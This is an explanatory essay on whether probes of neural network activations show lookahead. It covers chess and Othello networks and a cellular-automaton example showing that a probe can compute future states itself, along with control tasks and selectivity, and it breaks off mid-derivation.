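# When a probe computes the future itself: what nonlinear probes can and cannot show about lookahead in neural networks

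## What is a probe, and what would it mean for a network to look ahead?

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from the internal numbers of a larger neural network. For about a decade, researchers have used probes to find out what information those numbers carry, such as the grammar of a sentence or the position of the discs on a game board. More recently, they have trained probes to predict what a network will do later, like the move a chess network would play two turns from now or the words a language model has yet to write. If such a probe succeeds, the network may be planning ahead, but the probe's success isn't enough to show this, because a probe is itself a trained model and can compute part of the prediction on its own.

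### Activations and probes

A neural network converts its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. The vector of numbers at one layer for one input is called an activation. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a separate activation at each layer for every place in the input. In a language model, a place is a word or part of a word. In the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, it is a square of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela that has 15 layers and keeps 768 numbers per square at each layer.

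The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which trained a simple classifier on the activations at every layer without letting that training change the network. The procedure has changed little since. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes it in terms of two models. The original network turns an input x into an output and produces an activation h at some layer along the way. The probe takes h and guesses some property z of the input. To train the probe, researchers freeze the network, run many inputs through it, save the activations, label each one with the true value of z, and adjust the probe's weights until its guesses fit the labels. They then test the probe on inputs that weren't used in training. For example, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) probed a network trained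 on the board game Othello, using 80% of the activations to train the probe and reporting its error on the other 20%.

Probes differ mainly in the functions they can compute. A linear probe takes one weighted sum of the activation for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a vector of learned offsets. Such a probe can be very small. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes with 160 parameters on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game of pushing boxes onto targets. The agent keeps 32 numbers per square at each layer, and the probe had five possible answers.

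A bilinear probe compares two activations through a learned matrix. Jenner and colleagues used one to find where a future chess move would land. Let u be the activation on the square where the first move lands, and v the activation on some candidate square for the later move. The candidate's score is

vᵀAu + c

where A is a learned matrix and c a learned offset, and a softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into probabilities. The score is linear in v if u stays fixed and linear in u if v does, hence the name.

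A probe with one hidden layer is the simplest kind of multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It takes a first set of weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function), and takes weighted sums of the result:

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared all three forms on language tasks, using 1,000 hidden units by default for the MLP. The extra step allows combinations that no weighted sum can express, such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

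Scoring on held-out inputs guards against a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not against one that has learned a general rule, such as how a rook moves, because the rule works on new inputs too.

### Lookahead, heuristics and cached predictions

Lookahead means computing future moves or states and using them to choose the present output. For Leela, the question is whether the network does this in a single pass. The full engine also uses a tree search that tries out moves explicitly, but Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes a board and outputs a probability for every legal move.

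In one chess puzzle, White wins only by moving a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Suppose the network puts most of its probability on the knight move. It could have used lookahead, with some layers computing that the pawn will capture the knight, that the rook can then reach h4 and that the king will have no escape, and this result raising the knight move's score.

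A network could also reach the same answer by applying a heuristic to the current position. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to favour forks from the arrangement of the pieces, without representing any later move. A comparable rule for the puzzle might favour a knight sacrifice near the enemy king whenever a rook has a clear path along the fourth rank.

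The network might also rely on a cached prediction, a forecast that it learned in training and now retrieves whole. After many similar positions in training, it might associate this one with a rook landing on h4, and never represent the pawn's capture at all. The distinction is an old one in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, contrast algorithms that compute the value of an action at decision time, step by step, with algorithms that look up a value stored earlier. An algorithm can store forecasts of states as well as values. The successor representation, which Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, studied in people's reaction times, records for each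 state s how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state s′ afterwards:

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s)

The factor γ, a number below 1, gives distant steps less weight. M is entirely about the future, but looking up an entry doesn't involve simulating the steps in between.

Cached and computed predictions differ when something in a familiar situation changes. Russek and colleagues describe an agent that has learned the shortest route to a reward in a maze, after which the experimenter blocks a passage along that route. An algorithm that computes routes from single steps switches to the new shortest path as soon as it has information about the block. A cached forecast still runs through the blocked passage until new experience corrects it. The chess equivalent would be an extra black pawn on g4, in the rook's way. A network that works out the rook's path should drop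 the knight sacrifice, while one with a stored association may go on favouring it. The test is less conclusive in chess than in a maze, because a heuristic that checks for a clear fourth rank would also drop the sacrifice.

Some researchers define planning and search in ways that require more than lookahead. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Jenner and colleagues looked for a single line of future play in Leela, which is enough for lookahead. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

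### Predictable, computed, used

Suppose now that a probe on Leela's activations names h4 as the square where the rook will land. The bilinear probe of Jenner and colleagues did this sort of thing well: at its best layer it picked the landing square of the third move, counting each side's turn as one move, with 92% accuracy. A result like that can stand behind three quite different claims:

- The future state can be predicted from the activations.
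- The network computed the future state.
- The network used the future state to choose its output.

High accuracy on held-out puzzles shows that the state can be predicted, but it isn't enough to show that the network computed it. All three of the networks imagined above could yield an accurate probe. The network with the heuristic represents the rook's position, the clear rank and the exposed king, and a capable enough probe could work out the mate from these. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The network with the cached prediction is harder to classify, because it does hold a forecast of h4 that a probe could read out, but neither the network nor the probe has worked through the moves.

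A network can also compute a future state that does not determine its choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela favours the winning move but the final output does not. In these positions, probes still recover the later moves of the winning line, and interfering with the activations on the squares of those moves still lowers the probability of the winning move. Leela plays a different move, which is a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. So the future line has some influence on the output, but the last layers outweigh it.

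Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, build the separation into their definition of planning. They require an internal feature that points to a later word, and suppressing that feature must change the next word and at least one word in between, and make the later word disappear from the text. When the small language model Gemma-2-2B ended a line with "habit" to rhyme with "grab it", the features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so they class the case as improvisation.

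Experiments of this kind give direct evidence about whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The central difficulty with probes comes before that question, in deciding when a probe's ability to predict a future state shows that the network computed that state. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats this difficulty as a reason to look for methods other than probing, since what the probe has learned is easily confused with what the model represents.

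### Why researchers use nonlinear probes

A powerful probe can do its own computing. Allowing only linear probes would limit this, but networks do not always store information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The Othello network is the best-known example. Li and colleagues trained it on sequences of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and then probed for whether each square was currently black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than the 27 to 29% error of linear probes on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but still got about 26% wrong on the random network. A researcher who used only linear probes could easily have concluded that the trained network did not accurately represent the board.

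Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a single state vector, are an even clearer example. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. Networks with 48 or 64 units reproduced at least 95% of the sequences exactly, so the state vector had to contain the symbols. But when the researchers looked for a separate linear subspace for each place in the sequence and tried to swap symbols there, almost none of the swaps worked. The networks had stored each symbol at a different scale, and swaps designed for that scheme worked 83 to 87% of the time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists other shapes found in larger models, including circles for the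 days of the week and spirals for numbers in addition.

Later work on Othello complicates the case for nonlinear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The network had stored the board linearly, as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Converting between the two requires knowing whose turn it is, since a disc is black if it is mine on an odd-numbered move or yours on an even-numbered one. That is an exclusive-or, which a hidden layer can compute easily and a linear probe cannot. So the nonlinear probe had found something real, but it had probably done the last step of the computation itself. That step was small because the target was the current board. If the target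 were several moves ahead, the step could be the entire forward simulation.

Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A wide random network turns its input into so many nonlinear features that a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation with two hidden variables in which a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. At that width, the probe did as well on the untrained network as on a trained one.

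A failed probe is no easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. A linear probe that finds no future moves may have missed a plan that the network stores along a curve, at an unexpected scale, or under labels that nobody tried. A probe with a large hidden layer is less likely to miss the plan, but it may compute a plan itself if the activations hold only the present position.

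## Why can a probe find future moves that the network never computed?

Suppose a network stores a full description of the present state and computes nothing further from it. A probe can still predict the future perfectly from the network's activations if it decodes that state and applies the rules that determine what happens next.

### The argument and its premises

Write s for the current state, such as a chess position, and h(s) for the activation that the network produces in that state. Write F(s) for the future fact that the probe has to predict, such as the square where a rook will land. If different states always produce different activations, then h has an inverse, h⁻¹, which turns an activation back into its state. Now consider the probe

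g = F ∘ h⁻¹

which first recovers the state and then applies F. For every state,

g(h(s)) = F(h⁻¹(h(s))) = F(s)

so this probe is always right. It is right whether the network plans ten moves ahead or merely copies its input. The argument rests on three premises:

- Different states produce different activations.
- The current state determines the future fact.
- The probes that the researcher trains can express F ∘ h⁻¹, or something close to it.

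A transformer's activations keep the whole input, even though its layers contain many operations that can discard information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give a transformer language model the same activation at the last position. For any two prompts, the activations coincide only for a set of weight values so small that random starting weights have probability zero of falling in it, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

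The theorem applies even to an untrained transformer with random weights, so the activations of a network that has not learned to plan still identify its input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves, which determines the board, so activations that identify the moves also identify the board.

However, an inverse can be complicated. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt word by word, running the network on each candidate for the next word and keeping the one whose activation matches. An ordinary probe can't run this search and has to recover the state with a few weighted sums and ReLUs. The theorem also has exceptions, such as networks that round their numbers coarsely.

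The state fully determines the future when a puzzle has fixed rules and the player always makes the same move in the same position. Where chance plays a part, F(s) becomes a set of probabilities, and the best possible probe makes the best guess that the state allows. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a language model had learned an artificial grammar that picks at random among several ways to continue, and probes with a hidden layer clearly beat random guessing only for the very next symbol. The randomness may explain part of this result, since it may leave little about later symbols that any probe could predict from the state.

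The target is often the network's own later behaviour, such as the move it will play two turns from now. F then includes both the rules of the game and how the network chooses moves. To compute F exactly, a probe would have to imitate the network in positions that have not arisen, which is far more than a small probe can do. But a probe can still score well by approximating F, and most published accuracies are below 100%.

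So whether the argument applies in practice depends mostly on which functions the probe can compute. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) describes the concern, which arose in language research, that an overly complex probe may have "learned the task" itself. The paper adds that choosing a probe only for its accuracy reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the network's representation of it. This point can be stated precisely in terms of mutual information.

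### A ring of twenty cells

A small example satisfies all three premises exactly. Twenty cells sit in a circle, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Martin, Odlyzko and Wolfram (1984) worked out how such rings behave in *Algebraic Properties of Cellular Automata*. The "network" only copies its input, without looking ahead, so its activation is the list of twenty cells.

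To predict a cell one step ahead, a probe needs the exclusive-or of its neighbours a and b. Two ReLU units compute this exactly:

a ⊕ b = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

If a and b are equal, both terms are zero. If they differ, one term is 1 and the other is 0. A probe with two hidden units can therefore predict the cell perfectly. A linear probe can correctly predict the cell for at most three of the four combinations of a and b. When trained in the usual way on random states, it does no better than chance, because neither neighbour on its own is correlated with the answer.

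Here the network represents only the present, in the plainest possible form. The linear probe fails and the probe with a hidden layer succeeds because the rule of the ring is nonlinear and the probe has to supply it. Researchers tend to read this pattern of results as a sign of a nonlinear representation.

One might expect a prediction four steps ahead to need a much bigger probe. Consider two steps first. The cell at position i will be the exclusive-or of what its neighbours become after one step:

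(s₍ᵢ₋₂₎ ⊕ s₍ᵢ₎) ⊕ (s₍ᵢ₎ ⊕ s₍ᵢ₊₂₎) = s₍ᵢ₋₂₎ ⊕ s₍ᵢ₊₂₎

The middle cell appears twice and cancels, which leaves two cells, just as for one step.

Martin and colleagues turn this cancellation into algebra. They write a state as a polynomial in which the coefficient of xⁱ is the value of cell i. Multiplying by x moves every value one place along the ring, and multiplying by x⁻¹ moves it one place back. Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. One step of the ring is then multiplication by

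T = x + x⁻¹

and t steps are multiplication by Tᵗ. Squaring T twice gives

T² = x² + 2 + x⁻² = x² + x⁻²

T⁴ = x⁴ + 2 + x⁻⁴ = x⁴ + x⁻⁴

because 2 equals 0 modulo 2. So the value of a cell four steps from now is the exclusive-or of two present cells, one four places to the left and one four places to the right. The probe again needs just two hidden units, connected to different cells.

Three steps are harder than four:

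T³ = T² · T = x³ + x + x⁻¹ + x⁻³

The probe now has to combine four cells. For seven steps, T⁷ = T⁴ · T² · T has eight terms, so it has to combine eight. In general, the number of cells doubles for every 1 in the binary form of t:

| Steps ahead | In binary | Distance of the cells needed, in each direction | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1, 3 | 4 |
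| 4 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 101 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 110 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 111 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 1000 | 8 | 2 |

The pattern in the table holds up to nine steps. Beyond that, the two sides start to meet around the ring, and some later states are identical to earlier ones. For example, sixteen places to the right on a ring of twenty is the same as four places to the left, so the state sixteen steps ahead is the same as the state four steps ahead.

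Even the eight-cell case is within reach of an ordinary probe. Let n be the number of 1s among the eight cells. Their exclusive-or is 1 when n is odd, and eight ReLU units can compute it:

ReLU(n) − 2 ReLU(n − 1) + 2 ReLU(n − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(n − 7)

A probe for all twenty cells at once would need 160 hidden units, well below the 1,000 that Hewitt and Liang used by default. But training also has to find the right cells. There are 125,970 ways to choose the eight cells needed to predict seven steps ahead, but only 190 ways to choose the two needed to predict eight steps ahead, so a probe may well learn to predict eight steps ahead more easily than seven. If accuracy dipped at seven steps and recovered at eight, that pattern would come entirely from the ring's rule.

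The probe can also compute the state four steps ahead directly from the present one, without computing the states in between. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, notes that efficient methods for computing powers give the state of such a system after t steps, and repeated squaring reaches a thousand steps with a small number of multiplications. "Simulating" the future therefore includes any computation that produces the future state from the present one, even if it takes a shortcut.

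The ring also shows that the network can lose some information about the present without hurting the probe. On a ring with an even number of cells, Martin and colleagues prove, every state that can arise from an earlier one has exactly four possible predecessors. A network that gave all four the same activation would no longer identify the present state, but a probe could still predict every later state from it. The exact condition for a perfect probe of unlimited power is

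if h(s) = h(s′), then F(s) = F(s′)

which means that the network may merge two states as long as they have the same future.

No known formula skips from a chess position to the one four moves later. The shortcut works on the ring because the effects of separate cells add up modulo 2, and Martin and colleagues point out that their algebra does not apply to rules without this property. In chess, the effect of a move depends on where all the other pieces stand. Still, the ring shows that the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a probe has to compute, and many chess positions also have futures that are easy to predict. If a player has only one legal reply and the move after it is an obvious recapture, a probe can find both from simple features of the board.

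### Why testing on new states gives no protection

The ring has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 10,000 of them to predict the state four steps ahead, then tests it on 10,000 others. A probe that had only memorised the training states would get about half of the cells right by chance, while one that had learned the rule would get all of them right, because the same rule applies to every state.

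But a probe comes to do the forward simulation by learning the rule. Nanda and colleagues warn that an expressive probe may be "computing or memorizing" a feature instead of extracting it. A good score on new inputs is evidence against memorising, but not against computing. Control tasks, which give the inputs random labels, also measure memorising.

A stricter split between training and test states doesn't help much. If the researcher trained only on states with ten or fewer 1s and tested on the rest, the two cells that matter would still take all four combinations during training, and the probe's rule would carry over to the new states without a mistake. More data doesn't help either. Extra examples make it easier for the probe to find the right cells, so a probe that simulates becomes more accurate as the training set grows, as we would also expect of a probe that reads out a stored plan.

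A probe may learn a much simpler rule than the one the researcher has in mind. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for traces of the paths a language model could have taken but didn't. In one experiment, a probe that detected which option the model had chosen could find the answer by elimination. It could pass that test on any number of new cases, even if the model had never represented where the other paths led.

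### The step that the Othello probe supplied

The original nonlinear probes of the Othello network also did a small part of the computation themselves. The network stores the board as "mine" and "yours", and the probes had to convert this to black and white. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the objection that the probes, rather than the model, may have computed the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurements on the same trained network but trained the probes on much less data, about 4,700 positions per square. The table gives the share of squares each kind of probe got wrong, using the best layer where a study tested several.

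| Probe and target | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| One hidden layer, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| One hidden layer, mine/yours/empty | not tested | not tested | 1.5% |

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggests that the hidden layer picked out two facts and combined them. Let w be 1 if the player to move is White, and let m be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to that player. Then, for any occupied square,

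black = w ⊕ m

This is the same function that predicts the ring one step ahead, and a linear probe fails on it for the same reason. The network's code for a black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move, so over a whole game neither code stands for black more often than for white.

Nanda tested this by training a linear probe only on odd-numbered moves, where the player to move is always the same. Its accuracy was close to perfect, and it also worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once Nanda swapped its answers for the two colours. This is what we would expect if the network stores "mine" and "yours" and the probe converts them to black and white.

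The last column of the table also supports this. The same kind of probe, trained on the same small number of positions, got 10.8% of the squares wrong for black and white but only 1.5% for mine and yours. In the original study, where the probe had far more data, the error for black and white was almost as low as 1.5%. This is probably because a probe needs fewer examples to read out a stored fact than to learn to combine two facts.

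Researchers did not know the answer beforehand. Nanda recounts that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of the original study and later of the follow-up, thought that the network's representation was itself nonlinear.

Nanda describes an extreme possibility in which a powerful model, used as a probe, extracts the list of moves and works out the board from scratch. This is F ∘ h⁻¹ again, with the present board as the target. The actual probe cannot have done this, because it did badly on a network with random weights. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the activations of a random transformer of this type still identify the moves, and the moves determine the board. The probe failed because one hidden layer could not compute the board from those activations.

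The error rate of Li and colleagues' probes also fell through the layers of the trained network, from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, although the probes had the same form at every layer. The network evidently did most of the computation. It had to work out which discs each move had flipped, and the probe only had to convert the result from one colour scheme to another.

Part of the accuracy required very little computation from either the network or the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with a board on which nobody flips discs, so each disc keeps its original colour. Judging by the reported figures, this no-flip board still matches the true one on about 80% of the squares. The linear probe for black and white did worse, so the placement of the discs is enough to explain its score. The probe with a hidden layer closed 45% of the gap between the no-flip board's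 score and a perfect score, and the linear probe for mine and yours closed 92%. A probe for future moves could gain accuracy with as little computation, for instance because most pieces on a chessboard will still be on the same squares two moves later.

### What the argument leaves open

A network with a successful probe may still have planned. Suppose that, besides the copier, the ring has a second device that calculates the state four steps ahead and stores it with the present state. A probe with a hidden layer scores 100% on both devices. On the second, it might read out the stored answer or compute the exclusive-or from the present cells. The score is the same either way because training rewards only correct predictions.

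Real networks can resemble the second device. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban and found future moves stored in particular channels of its hidden state. Each of these channels is assigned a direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will later be pushed in that direction. The evidence includes the network's weights, which extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network's plan would exist even if a probe trained on it also did some simulating of its own.

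A probe's accuracy can also come from both sources. Sion lists several reasons why a decoder might recover a possible future from a language model: the model may encode general relations in its environment, it may have worked out the consequences during the task, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. These can all be true at once. In chess, a network might compute the opponent's reply while the probe adds the move after it, much as the Othello network computed the board and the probe added the colours.

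The most direct way to rule out simulation by the probe is to make the probe too weak to do it. Researchers design the probe, but they can't do much about the network's memory of its input or the rules of the game.

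## How far does limiting the probe's capacity help?

A probe that can only compute functions much simpler than a game's rules cannot simulate the game, so any future state it recovers must already be in the activations in a simple form. Researchers can weaken a probe in several ways. Most of these prevent memorising well but are much less effective at preventing the probe from learning a short rule.

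### Ways to weaken a probe

The most common limit is to use a linear or bilinear probe, which has no hidden layer. A researcher can tighten this by limiting the rank of the probe's matrix, which means building it as a product of two thinner matrices:

W = LR

If L has r columns and R has r rows, the probe receives only r weighted sums of the activation. For a bilinear probe on activations of 768 numbers, a full matrix has 589,824 entries, while L and R at rank 10 have 15,360 in total. Pimentel and colleagues also limit the size of the weights. They add a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Weight decay, a more common penalty, uses the sum of the squared weights.

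An MLP probe has two further settings, the number of hidden units and the number of layers. With one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the probe's output as the activation moves along a straight line. A unit in a second layer can add a bend on each straight piece between the existing bends, so the number of bends can multiply.

Researchers can also train the probe on less data. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of separate facts. This helps prevent memorising, but a probe that simulates needs to learn only the general rule.

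Another option is to limit the probe's input to part of the board. The 160-parameter Sokoban probes of Bush and colleagues receive the activation of a single square, and the bilinear chess probe of Jenner and colleagues compares two squares at a time. On the ring, if each place held only its own cell, a probe at one place could not predict even one step ahead, because it would also need both neighbours. This limit helps only while the network keeps its information local. Transformers copy information between positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activation at a language model's last position almost always identifies the whole prompt. A probe given one position may therefore have all the information it needs to simulate the future steps itself.

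### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it for every occurrence of that word. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and remembering its label.

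Their second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
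| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency, 1,000 hidden units with weight decay | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |

In predicting parts of speech, the large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, yet it could memorise random labels for almost the entire vocabulary. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

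Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently than accuracy did. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. Control tasks were designed to detect this kind of reliance, and they work well for that purpose.

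Hewitt and Liang also made an observation closer to the problem of lookahead. Their MLP probe often tagged a word like "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They hypothesise that the MLP picked up two facts separately, that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name, and combined them itself. If so, the probe was computing something, and a control task would not have measured this. As *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out, the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most common label for any word it has not seen.

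### Why a probe that learns the rules is highly selective

For lookahead, high selectivity doesn't imply that the network's representation encodes the property being probed. Researchers still treat selectivity as evidence about the network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

A probe can be highly selective even when the network only copies its input and has computed nothing. Suppose every state of the ring is given a random label, and a probe with two hidden units is trained on this network to predict it. On new states the probe gets 50% right. The same probe, trained instead on the true value of a cell four steps ahead, can get 100% right. Its selectivity is then 50 points, the most that any probe can have over chance on a yes-or-no question, and well above the 33 points of the most selective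 probe in Hewitt and Liang's study.

Choosing the probe by its selectivity would make the problem worse. Shrinking the probe reduces its ability to memorise random labels, but its accuracy on the ring's real future stays at 100% down to two hidden units. A researcher would therefore choose the two-unit probe, whose weights contain the ring's rule and almost nothing else. A chess probe that has learned how rooks move and when players recapture would also gain selectivity, because this knowledge doesn't help it predict random landing squares.

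Scrambling the activations instead of the labels has the same weakness. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that when both checks use the probe's loss, they differ only in terms that depend on the randomisation and on how common each label is. On the ring, the probe would fail on scrambled activations and succeed on the real ones, so we would again wrongly credit the network with lookahead.

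A control task can test for something other than memorising, if the researcher knows what to test for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by working out only a state's position. One control task gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe could learn only from the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.26 on a Qwen model and 0.28 on a Llama model.

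For lookahead, the equivalent would be labels from a made-up rule that is about as complex as the real one but that the network had no reason to compute. On the ring, the rule could be the exclusive-or of the cells three places to the left and five to the right. The two-unit probe would learn this perfectly too, so its selectivity would drop to zero. That would show that the probe can compute the future itself, but not that it did, because a network that also stores the future would give the same result. In chess, it is hard to say which made-up rule would be as complex as the real one.

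### Probes that run the network again

Some probes have few trainable weights but can still do a lot of computation. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) introduced one, called V-probing, to study a small language model trained only on artificial school mathematics. In each problem, some quantities depend on others. For example, a problem might state that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ask for Y. The shortest solution computes X and Y but not E. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had identified the necessary quantities before it wrote the first line of its solution.

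An ordinary probe has a fixed list of answers, but V-probing has to work for any quantity in the problem. It therefore adds the quantity's name to the end of the text, between special markers, and runs the frozen model on the longer text. A linear classifier then reads the last layer's activation at the final marker. The researchers also train a small adapter, a rank-8 change to the vectors that represent the input words, so that the model can handle the unfamiliar format. On medium-difficulty problems that end with the question, the classifier identified correctly whether a quantity was necessary 94.7 to 99.8% of the time, depending on the length of the solution. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to "plan ahead".

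The whole model lies between the adapter and the classifier, and it processes the name of the quantity through all its layers. It could trace the dependencies at that point, without having done so when it first read the problem. High accuracy would show that the model can find the necessary quantities when prompted, but not that it had already listed them.

Control tasks are also harder to interpret when the probe runs the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt to get answers from a frozen model. It reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real labels. Accuracy on the control task's random labels is supposed to measure the probe's capacity alone, but a probe that runs the model can use the model's capacity to learn those labels.

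Random layers can perform useful computation when the parts of the model before and after them are trained. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the middle layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the input vectors and the output layer. These models scored 100% on adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, looking up values in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance. Training the output layer alone, which amounts to a linear probe, gave 0.4% on new sums modulo 199. V-probing changes the input vectors far less than training them does, so its comparison with a random model is still informative, but the random model is not a neutral baseline.

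Part 2.1 has better evidence than the classifier's accuracy. The researchers tested the model on problems where they had replaced the question, which made the model include more unnecessary quantities in its solutions. The classifier correctly classified 90 to 96% of all quantities in these problems, but only 17 to 49% of the unnecessary ones that the model went on to compute. It usually labeled those necessary. The training labels were the correct answers, so training didn't reward the classifier for copying the model's mistakes. The shared mistakes suggest that the classifier's answers come from the same computation that guides the model's writing, although they don't show when that computation happens.

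### A limit on what a small probe can memorise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used V-probing on larger language models and defended it with a proof. Suppose there are N training examples whose labels are independent coin flips, and the activations carry no information about them. Suppose also that the trained weights can hold at most P bits. Then the probe's expected training accuracy a has the limit

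a ≤ 1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · P/N)

The proof works by counting bits. Let Y be the list of labels and Ŷ the list of predictions. The predictions can contain information about the labels only if it passed through the weights, so they contain at most P bits of it. The labels contain N bits in total. The uncertainty H that remains about the labels, for someone who knows the predictions, is therefore at least

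H(Y | Ŷ) ≥ N − P

A prediction that is right with probability a leaves at most

h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of uncertainty about its label. This is one bit for a pure guess and zero for a prediction that is always right. Over all N examples the total is at most N · h(a), where a is the average accuracy. Putting the two inequalities together gives

h(a) ≥ 1 − P/N

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a limit in the other direction:

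h(a) ≤ 1 − (2 / ln 2)(a − 1/2)²

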